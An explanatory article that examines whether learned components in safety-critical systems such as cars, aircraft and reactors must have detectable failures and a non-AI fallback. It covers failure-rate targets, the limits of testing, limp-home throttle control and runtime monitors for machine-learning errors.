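# Must machine learning in safety-critical systems have detectable failures and an AI-free fallback?

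## Background: critical functions, safe states and limp-home mode

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. Common examples are airliners, nuclear reactors, car brakes, railway signals and radiotherapy machines. Engineers built most of these without machine learning, and over many decades they developed methods for keeping the danger low. More recently, developers have started adding machine learning to such systems, often for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote.

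Some engineers and regulators would let a learned component perform a safety-critical function only if its failures can be detected in time and a fallback that contains no AI can then take over. This position has no founding text or settled name, but it can be called the "limp-home argument", after the reduced mode in which a car with a faulty engine sensor can still reach a garage. Judging the comparison requires knowing how engineers dealt with failure before machine learning.

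### Faults, hazards and assurance

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures and hazards. A fault is a defect in a part, such as a corroded connector or a wrong line of code. A failure happens when the part stops working properly, for instance when the corroded connector makes a sensor send the wrong voltage. A hazard is a condition of the whole system in which a harmful accident can happen. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in software products, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This is a hazard even if the pavement is empty and nobody gets hurt. A hazardous failure is a wrong or missing output that can lead to harm if nothing corrects it.

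Safety is also different from reliability. The same chapter illustrates this with the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer even if the walls are thin. Limp-home mode is like the relief valve because it deals with what happens after something goes wrong.

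No system is perfectly safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system meets this standard. Engineers often present the evidence and argument in an assurance case, a document that breaks one large claim ("this aircraft is safe to fly") into smaller ones until each is supported by a test, a measurement or an analysis.

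### How rare failures have to be

The best-known limit on failure rates comes from civil aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once in the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, convert this requirement into a rate. A modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate can be no worse than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

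Many other industries start from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, which grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that work continuously, the levels correspond to these rates:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, for one system |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
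| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

According to the National Academies, traffic lights at an intersection could require SIL 1, while an airliner's electronic flight controls would need SIL 4.

The safety target for self-driving cars is less firm than the aviation figure because it rests on a judgement about public reaction. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or roughly one in four million hours of driving at an average of 25 miles an hour. They think the public will not forgive self-driving cars that are only somewhat better than this, and they describe a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better as widely accepted. That would be one fatal accident in 400 million to 4 billion hours, which is comparable to airliners.

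Engineers cannot demonstrate such rates by testing alone. If a system has run for a given time without failing, and they know nothing else about it, their best forecast is an even chance that it will run for that long again without failing. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, they would need about a billion hours of tests, which would take more than 100,000 years with one copy of the system and more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel.

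Airliners can be certified because engineers understand their critical parts almost completely and can argue from the design that no dangerous faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, given this argument, a failure-free test supports a forecast of safe operation about ten times as long as the test. For example, 10,000 hours of testing can support the 100,000 hours that a new system with few copies in service might need to run safely in its first year. Each year of service then adds evidence for the next. They warn that this reasoning may not apply to systems with learned components, because nobody understands those components well enough to argue from the design that no dangerous faults remain.

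### Safe states and degraded modes

Because parts fail, designers decide in advance what the system will do when one does. This is easiest when the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. In railway signalling, the classic example, a current runs through the rails and holds a relay in place, and the signal can show green only while the relay stays there. When a train arrives, its axles divert the current, the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a flat battery also turns the signal red. The signal is called fail-safe because a failure puts it in the state that stops trains.

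An airliner in mid-flight has no equivalent of the red signal. Its flight controls must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure. Aircraft with electronic controls therefore carry several flight-control computers, and if one fails, the others keep moving the rudder and flaps.

Many systems have degraded modes, in which they continue with less performance or fewer functions. For example, an engine may keep running at reduced power. Designs for automated driving can have several levels of degradation. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a normal mode and four others, called detour, comfort stop, safe stop and emergency stop.

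### Limp-home mode in an engine controller

In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In newer ones, sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer works out how far the throttle should open, and a small motor turns it. Designers most fear a runaway, in which the engine delivers high power the driver didn't ask for. Complaints of this kind about Toyota cars led to a US federal investigation, and NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes in detail how the Toyota Camry's throttle control handles a fault.

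The pedal has two sensors. Each sends a voltage between 0 and 5 volts, and the two signals differ by 0.8 volts, so a healthy pedal can produce only a narrow range of voltage pairs. The computer checks every reading against this range. A broken wire or a short circuit typically pushes one voltage to an extreme, and a failing sensor changes the difference between the two.

When a reading falls outside the allowed range and the computer flags one sensor as faulty, it stores a trouble code, turns on a warning light and takes the driver's commands from the other sensor. It also caps the throttle at 10 to 15 degrees above idle, depending on the engine, out of a full range of 84 degrees. Pressing the brake closes the throttle to idle, in case the second sensor fails too. The car can still move slowly, so the driver can pull over or limp home.

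The car reacts differently to other faults. If the computer can validate neither pedal sensor, the engine only idles. If the throttle motor malfunctions, the electronics cut its power and springs return the valve to an almost closed position. If the processor fails, the engine shuts off. The designers did not choose shutdown for every fault because, according to NASA, a stranded car can itself be a hazard. In *Electronic Throttle Control*, Mauser and Thurner (1999) describe the same reasoning at Siemens. The Siemens controller had four modes (intact, extended limp home, limp home and safety stop) and was designed to keep the engine running as long as possible, partly because drivers in very cold regions need the heater.

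German carmakers turned this into a common scheme called E-Gas. The chipmaker Texas Instruments (2023) credits it to a working group of their industry association, the VDA, and recommends it as a well-trusted design for other systems where it fits. Texas Instruments describes three levels. Level 1 computes the function itself, Level 2 checks Level 1's results against a selected set of parameters, and Level 3 is an additional external element that checks the levels below. Under the guidelines listed in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's summary of the scheme, monitoring should be simple, reactions should come in stages, and the system may stop the engine only when no other controllable reaction is left.

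The arrangement works because the problem is simple. Engineers know beforehand how the two voltages should compare when the sensors are working normally, so checking one against the other exposes most faults. The backup rule is also simple, which is to use the remaining sensor and keep the throttle nearly shut. The resulting very low speed is acceptable in most places for a short while.

Even so, it can fail. Two simultaneous faults could put both voltages inside the lane, where they look just like a pressed pedal. The computer would then open the throttle, in principle all the way, and store no trouble code. NASA's engineers produced this by carefully choosing the electrical resistances, and found no sign of it in cars on the road. They also found a case where the cap failed. With a particular partial short between the two sensor signals, the computer detected the fault and entered limp-home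 mode as intended. But after the driver had switched the ignition off and on again, a slow press of the pedal could open the throttle fully. These laboratory results do not explain the complaints. A NASA engineer quoted by the US Department of Transportation said the team had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations.

### A broken part and a wrong answer

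In the Siemens study, faulty torque requests are a closer parallel to machine learning than any fault in the pedal. Other units in a car, such as the automatic gearbox, can request more torque from the engine over the car's data network. Mauser and Thurner calculated that much less than 1 percent of single faults lead to a runaway, and that faulty torque requests account for most of that probability. The throttle controller cannot recognise such a request as faulty, so it carries it out even though the controller itself is working correctly. The E-Gas guidelines make the sending unit responsible for the content of its messages, which helps only if engineers can show that those messages are correct.

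Ordinary sensors can also give wrong answers without appearing broken. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) examines an electronic power-steering unit whose sensors can fail by "shutdown" or by "drift". A drifting sensor seems to work but gives false readings, and the car may begin to steer itself. The remedy is to install three sensors and take a majority vote, so that two good sensors override a bad one. This depends on the sensors failing separately.

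A learned component makes errors as part of its normal operation. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its errors on the training examples are small. Those errors rarely reach zero, and even a perfect score would not guarantee correct answers on new examples. Engineers also have no full specification of things like what a pedestrian looks like, so they cannot check the network against one. The network can therefore classify a road as empty when a person is standing in it, even if the processor, memory and code have no faults, and this output has the same form as a correct one. The National Academies reproduce a well-known example in which AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, labels a picture of a school bus as an ostrich after somebody has changed the pixels too slightly for the human eye to notice. Three copies of the network would not help in the way that three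 steering sensors do, because all three would make the same error.

Mistakes are a particular danger on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the component was trained on, and existing methods have trouble identifying them. The frequency of errors is a separate problem. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which they call excellent on the image benchmark ImageNet, with the 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems can require, and conclude that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is rough, because the first figure counts errors per picture while the second is a standard for failures in service, and many picture errors are harmless or vanish in the next frame. But the two numbers differ by a factor of 50 million, which is too much for these differences to explain fully.

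Conventional safety arguments are of little use for machine learning. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that they traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe across all its functions. Determinism is often easier to prove, because engineers can make a trained network return the same output for the same input, but they lack proof that the outputs are safe. The IET concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments, and the limp-home argument is one candidate. It leaves the learned component unproven and puts the protection around it. *Safety* recommends much the same approach, treating every learned model as an unreliable part from which one can still build a safe system. The engine controller could do this by comparing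 two voltages with a known gap between them, but a camera image has no second value to check it against.

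## The claim and its argument, premise by premise

Applying the engine controller's arrangement to machine learning gives a rule with two conditions. A learned component may perform a safety-critical function only if a monitor detects its hazardous failures early enough to act on them (the detection condition), and an AI-free fallback can then keep the system safe or bring it to a safe state (the fallback condition). A monitor checks the learned component, its inputs or the whole system, and signals a problem.

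Winther and Fredriksen (2025) come closest to this in print, in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They consider a plant or vehicle whose existing control software also keeps it safe, and ask what engineers must show before an AI controller takes over routine control. First, a monitor must detect when the system leaves set bounds and return control to the existing software before anything unsafe happens. Second, the existing software must then be able to keep the system out of the unsafe state. Third, neither the AI nor the monitor may be able to prevent the existing software from doing this.

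Winther and Fredriksen want to permit more AI. They think engineers could use very capable systems without having to prove them safe. The limp-home argument instead makes the same design a requirement, which rules out learned components that lack it.

### What the claim could mean

The words "only if" make the two conditions necessary. It is much harder to defend the claim that they are sufficient, which would make any learned component acceptable once it has a monitor and a backup. The last item on Winther and Fredriksen's list already goes beyond the two conditions, because a backup is useless if the AI's failure also disables it. Safeguards can also create new hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a fire-suppression system for an electronics bay. Engineers must then analyse how that system could itself fail.

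Taken literally, the detection condition requires a system to detect every hazardous failure, and hardly any system would pass. Even the Camry's pedal check missed the double fault that NASA's engineers constructed in the laboratory. A workable version would set a minimum for detection coverage, the share of hazardous failures that the monitor catches in time. If a component failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the target were 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor could miss only one failure in 100,000. Engineers would then need evidence that the monitor achieves that coverage, not just that the design includes one.

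The rule's scope also matters, because a reason for keeping learned components out of an airliner's flight controls may not apply to traffic lights. A SIL 1 function such as traffic lights is allowed to fail as often as once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

On a strict reading, the fallback must perform the same function as the learned component. This would rule out using neural networks to detect pedestrians, because nobody knows how to write an AI-free program that does it equally well. A looser reading requires only that the whole system can reach a safe state. A car that loses its pedestrian detection can do this by stopping at the roadside, but an airliner can't stop in flight.

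The version of the claim that is easiest to defend takes the weaker option each time. It applies to functions whose required failure rate is too low for engineers to demonstrate directly, and it requires them to have failure detection and an AI-free route to safety that together are good enough to meet that rate.

### The five premises

The argument for the claim has five steps:

1. Critical functions must fail extremely rarely.
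2. Neither testing nor an understanding of how it works can justify that much confidence in a learned component.
3. Safety must therefore not rest on the learned component.
4. It must rest on something that notices the component's failure and takes over.
5. That something must not be learned, because engineers could not justify confidence in it either.

The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a critical system with this failure rate has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems. But the right target depends on the use. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk because human surgeons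 are quite prone to failure.

Some engineers doubt that a learned component has a failure rate. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, reported that the committees writing guidance on AI in aviation were arguing about this, much as engineers have long argued about ordinary software. The doubters' argument is that software does not wear out and a program is either correct or incorrect. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reply that inputs arrive unpredictably, so errors do too, and it makes sense to ask how often they occur.

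The rate therefore describes a component in a particular environment. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital. If another hospital with a very different mix of patients adopts it, cases that were rare in training may be common there, and the error rate goes up.

### What testing can show

Littlewood and Strigini treat the failure rate as unknown and update a belief about it as the test hours accumulate. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

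t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives the even odds described earlier. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100 is 91 percent, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who wants to conclude that there is an even chance of a million safe hours, but will test for only 1,000. The observer must essentially have believed that conclusion before the test.

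Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same limit through classical statistics. They considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion 10-hour missions, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they tested a single copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing faults as they appear does not improve reliability enough. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

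Repairs also weaken the evidence from earlier tests, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini think only another long run without failure can rule this out. The problem recurs with learned components because, according to the National Academies, engineers must keep retraining systems that work in open environments such as public roads, where new kinds of vehicles and objects appear. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a 2026 paper, describes methods for carrying evidence over from one version of a self-driving car's software to the next, but some of them assume the change was an improvement.

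Another idea is to run several separately written versions and assume they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

These limits apply to very low failure rates and to functions in constant use. For a SIL 1 function that is allowed one failure in 100,000 hours, a hundred copies could complete 100,000 hours of testing in six weeks. If none failed, the odds would be even that the function would run another 100,000 hours without failure. About four months of testing without failure would give 95 percent confidence, by classical statistics, that the function meets the required rate. Testing can therefore support some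 critical uses of a learned component if the test conditions match real ones.

Functions that act rarely can also be easier to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million-year test shrinks to 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. This could help with an emergency shutdown, but not with a car's vision system, which processes many images every second.

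Simulation now allows far more testing than was possible in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this and object to being quoted as having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. The level of dependability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. But when simulated tests are plentiful, the main doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. The simulator's realism is a serious concern for learned components, since the National Academies list the mismatch between simulated and real data among the causes of poor performance in service.

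### What prior confidence adds

Engineers usually have some opinion about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that opinion without claiming too much. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and engineers find it hard to justify one. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The analyst then considers every complete prior that fits this belief and uses the one with the most pessimistic result.

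One useful partial belief is the probability p that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. If it does contain some, they make it fail at an unknown rate λ. After r hours without failure, the chance of another n hours without failure is

[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(r + n))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λr)]

The analyst chooses the λ that makes this chance smallest. When the period ahead is ten times as long as the test, the results are:

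| Confidence before testing that there are no dangerous faults | Lowest chance of no failure in a period ten times as long as the test |
|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0% | 0% |

The tenfold extrapolation that Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper allows for aircraft software depends on a prior confidence near the top of this table. Even there, most of the assurance comes from that prior confidence. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults can already forecast at least a 90 percent chance of safe operation for any length of time, and the test raises this by only three percentage points.

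The stretch is also far too short to cover an aircraft type's whole life. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. The paper therefore relies on the step-by-step forecasts described earlier, each covering six months.

Learned components fall near the bottom of the table. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that self-driving software "cannot be expected to be fault-free", because it uses imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Analysts can start from a weaker belief, such as that fatal failures are probably rarer than some limit, and the method can also account for failures that have already happened. But they still need grounds for that belief, and a test of practical length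 cannot provide them when the limit is 10⁻⁹.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a counterpart to the six-monthly approach for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". Operators deploy the cars in stages, using a pessimistic forecast for a limited period ahead, and the forecast improves as safe operation continues. This keeps the early risk small, but it also means that part of the testing takes place on public roads before anyone has shown that the cars meet the final target.

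### Understanding how it works

With conventional software, the prior confidence comes from knowing how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby report in their 2025 paper that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from failing to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The verification methods behind this record are slow and expensive but elementary, consisting mainly of code reviews, automated code analysis and testing.

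Engineers cannot review a neural network in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers are left with methods such as random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), which give "very low confidence". *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, adds that the lack of a full specification also limits what testing can achieve. Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate such components for safety-critical use. Mathematicians can prove some properties of small networks, but the National Academies found that these proof methods do not scale to large ones.

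Much of this part of the argument also applies to ordinary software, which weakens it. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about conventional programs when they concluded that nobody could validate ultra-high dependability in a system relying on complex software. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical requirement for software error rates, because they could not be estimated well enough, and relied on good practice instead. Airliners flew with such software anyway, and the verification record since then has been excellent. If the inability to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ in advance were enough to disqualify a component, it would have disqualified flight-control software.

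Supporters of the limp-home argument can reply that engineers understand flight-control software and have decades of experience with it. This is a good reply, but a method's past success is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that observer should still expect a one in twelve chance that the next project will miss its target. For learned components in the most critical roles, engineers have neither the understanding nor a comparable record. Both could improve, so the second premise describes engineering today and may not always hold.

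### Where the rest of the argument can fail

Even if nobody can justify the required confidence in a learned component, the conclusion that safety must not rest on it depends on a further premise, that people should never accept an unproven risk. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini list other possibilities. Society could deploy the system with limited confidence that it meets its target, or set a less strict target for its first years. They would treat the second option openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Someone could accept everything above about testing and still choose this, particularly if the alternative is a human who makes more mistakes.

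Their 1993 paper describes the more cautious option of designing the surroundings so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, assessors were never to assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Plants that need a lower probability have to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms. This is the strongest precedent for the limp-home argument, and it predates modern machine learning.

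But separate protection can work without detecting a failure and taking over. A fence around a robot protects people even if nobody knows the robot's software has failed. The National Academies suggest adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), because these may still work well when a camera-based system fails to recognise an object. They also recommend caution before anything has failed. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and take a closer look.

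A monitor does not have to detect a failure of the AI itself. Winther and Fredriksen distinguish between checking the AI's outputs and checking the state of the system. They favour checking the state where it changes slowly enough, because the AI can then do unusual things as long as the system stays within its bounds. The detection condition is easier to defend if it can be met by a monitor that detects approaching danger, even when nobody knows whether the AI has made a mistake.

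The last premise, that the protection must not be learned, is the easiest to deny. A monitor matters only when the main component fails, so its own failure target may not need to be nearly as strict as 10⁻⁹. If a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand is enough, about 30,000 tests without a failure would support it with 95 percent confidence, and developers could run that many on a learned monitor. It would be harder to make the tests resemble the failures that actually occur.

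Some designs fall between the two extremes. Engineers normally prohibit a safety monitor from using the outputs of the learned components it guards. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) consider machine learning unsuitable for safety-critical tasks on its own because it inevitably makes rare errors. But they derive conditions under which a monitor can use those outputs and keep its formal safety guarantees, and report that doing so improves performance. If these conditions hold in practice, a complete ban on learning in the protective part is stricter than necessary.

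The argument supports a backup that engineers have good reason to trust, which at present usually means one without machine learning. Removing AI is not enough to make a backup trustworthy, because a large hand-written program can also be impossible to validate to 10⁻⁹, as Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993. They recommend putting safety functions into separate subsystems that are as simple as possible.

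### Trusting the guard or the component

In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call the approach behind the limp-home argument the "dependability" perspective. Its followers try to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that they can trust. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the "trustworthiness" perspective, whose followers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself, for example through better training data, testing and explanations of its outputs.

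Winther and Fredriksen strongly favour dependability. They worry that requiring the AI itself to be safe would force engineers to restrict it and lose much of its value. In one of their examples, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control, while a separate system with radar or lidar and simple rules prevents collisions. A mistake by the AI may then cause unnecessary braking, which they class as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. Their AI-free solution for keeping the car in its lane is less convincing as a general answer, since it requires a cable under the road.

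The choice of perspective affects whether a system can be allowed to keep learning during operation. Adelard concludes that assuring such systems is probably infeasible in most cases, because somebody would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Winther and Fredriksen would allow such learning, because their safety case treats the AI as a black box and depends on the parts around it, which do not change when the AI does. Adelard also favours looking at the whole system first, but only where the system can tolerate the AI's unreliability.

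In a 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby extend the dependability view to the safety frameworks in which companies and governments explain how they will manage the risks of advanced AI models. They found no mention of guards or layers of defence in the frameworks they examined. The usual remedy for a problem is to adjust the model, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They make a partial exception for proposals to build AI systems with a formal safety specification and a separate verifier. Their own recommendation is less strict than the limp-home argument, because they accept a second, independently developed component as an alternative to a guard. They warn that adding a second component probably improves safety more than it improves confidence, because nobody can say how much it helps in a given case.

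The National Academies support both perspectives in their report. They take the dependability view when they tell safety engineers to design systems that meet the target even though the learned components cannot. But they also conclude that developers must redesign those components to maintain verified levels of accuracy in all the conditions where they operate, and they call for components that can output an uncertainty estimate for each input.

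Bloomfield and Rushby accept in their 2024 paper that many systems will need some of each. A guard on a reactor can work from a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure. But a guard on a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles and pedestrians, which is difficult without machine learning.

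## What it means for a learned component's failure to be detectable

Whether a learned component's failure is detectable depends on four properties of the monitor that watches it: how many failures it catches (detection coverage), whether it catches them early enough (delay), how often it raises an alarm when the component is right (the false-alarm rate), and whether it keeps working when the component fails (independence). High coverage alone is not enough. A monitor could catch every failure of a car's pedestrian detector by raising an alarm at every camera image, but the car would then be unable to drive.

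### Four quantities

Engineers can measure coverage on test data for which they know the right answers. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use three figures, each a share of all test images. The safety gain is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. The residual hazard is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer. The availability cost is the share on which the component is right and the monitor rejects it anyway. If every error counts as hazardous, coverage is

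safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

Coverage is harder to measure in service, because a failure the monitor misses usually leaves no trace unless somebody gets hurt. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) recommends counting near misses as well as accidents, but some near misses are hard to see. A car may record passing a pedestrian at the required two metres only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way.

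How much delay in detecting a failure is acceptable depends on the time available. If harm follows T seconds after the failure, and the fallback needs R seconds to make the system safe, the alarm has to come within T − R seconds. *ReAP* (2026), which tests failure monitors for robots, reports how far into each failed run the first alarm came, as a fraction of the run's length. A missed failure counts as 1, so missing the hard cases does not improve a monitor's average. But the fraction does not show whether enough time was left to prevent harm.

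Computing time is often a small part of the delay. The driving monitor in *EvoEye* (2026) takes only 6 to 11 milliseconds per check. Waiting for more evidence takes longer, but designers do it to reduce false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 image in 100 and the camera takes ten images a second, a false alarm occurs about every ten seconds. One remedy is to act only after several warnings in a row, but the monitor then detects fewer failures. When ten consecutive warnings were required, the *EvoEye* monitor detected only 34.7 percent of the unsafe scenarios.

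Whether coverage measured in a test holds up in service depends on how independent the monitor is of the component it checks. The pedal check in the Camry worked because each sensor sent its own signal. A monitor that shares a camera, training data or a network with the component can fail for the same reason and at the same time. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system that is allowed to operate only on motorways in good weather and uses computer vision to check for fog. If the vision system misses fog, the car may drive in conditions it was not designed for.

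### Wrong answers and other warning signs

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists five ways the output of a part of an aircraft system can fail. The output can be missing, unwanted, too early, too late, or wrong in value. A simple timer can catch a missing or late output, so a software crash is usually easy to detect. A wrong value that arrives on time is much harder to detect, and the limp-home argument is mainly about this failure.

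Some designs rely on the component to detect its own failure, switch itself off and alert the backup. This works only if the component can detect its failures with high accuracy, and Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned perception systems can do so.

Monitors have no correct answer to compare a network's output with while the system is running, so they check for signs that tend to accompany errors, usually an unusual input or a low confidence score. But a network can be right about an image unlike any in its training data, or give a high score to a wrong answer about an ordinary image.

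In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) formally distinguish unusual inputs from wrong answers. Let f(x) be the component's answer to an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. An ideal monitor raises an alarm exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x), whereas an ideal novelty detector does so exactly when x comes from outside the training distribution, whatever the component answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, uses the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones.

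To find out how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues asked what a perfect novelty detector would achieve. They combined each of three standard collections of small images with nine sets of unusual ones. Some of the unusual images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned. Others were ordinary pictures that the researchers had brightened, blurred, pixelated, or altered to fool the network. Since they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a detector that made no mistakes about novelty.

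Even with unknown objects, where the network's answer to every novel image is wrong by definition, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse on the altered pictures. It also rejected many correct answers. For example, brightening the images reduced one network's accuracy from 94 to 80 percent, so if a detector had rejected all the brightened images, four out of five of the rejected answers would have been correct.

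The 7 percent probably understates the problem, because novel images were common in these tests and may be rare in service. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 percent of familiar images and on all novel ones. If half of all images are novel, a perfect novelty detector misses about 5 percent of the errors. If only 1 image in 100 is novel, the detector misses 83 percent of the errors, because most of them occur on familiar images.

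### Environment monitors

Adelard divides monitors for AI into three classes, according to whether they watch the component's inputs, its internal state or its outputs. Environment monitors watch the inputs, often along with readings from other sensors, to check that the system is inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

Sometimes a monitor only needs to compare numbers with limits. Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Their monitor checks whether the aircraft's distance, approach angles and tilt are within fixed ranges. Engineers can verify a rule like this by conventional means.

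The approach does not work when the domain cannot be expressed as limits on a few numbers. Adelard's example is an object detector designed for certain lighting conditions. Deciding whether an image meets those conditions is much more complex than checking a number and may be infeasible with current technology. Operators can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the surroundings, for instance by installing lamps and measuring the light level.

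Other environment monitors get their limits from the training data and look for out-of-distribution inputs. Many of them calculate a distance. The monitor turns each input x into a list of numbers e(x), often taken from inside the network, and compares it with the lists eᵢ for the training examples. One common score is the average squared distance to the k nearest examples:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖e(x) − eᵢ‖², summed over the k nearest examples

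The monitor raises an alarm if s(x) is above a threshold. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a version with k = 50 and 3,200 numbers for each input in *TRIM*. Another method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training examples, adjusting for how widely they spread in each direction.

Distances help only if the numbers capture what is new about the input. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn only the features their training task requires. Suppose a network has learned to tell cars from buses by length alone. A boat on a trailer is new in many respects, but if it is as long as a car, its numbers will be close to a car's. Developers respond by training on data that are as diverse as possible, which helps but cannot guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter later.

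Training data may contain no examples of the novel inputs an algorithm must reject, which raises the mathematical question of whether it can learn to detect them at all. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, identified a condition that every learnable case must satisfy, and proved that in some settings detection cannot be learned. They add that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

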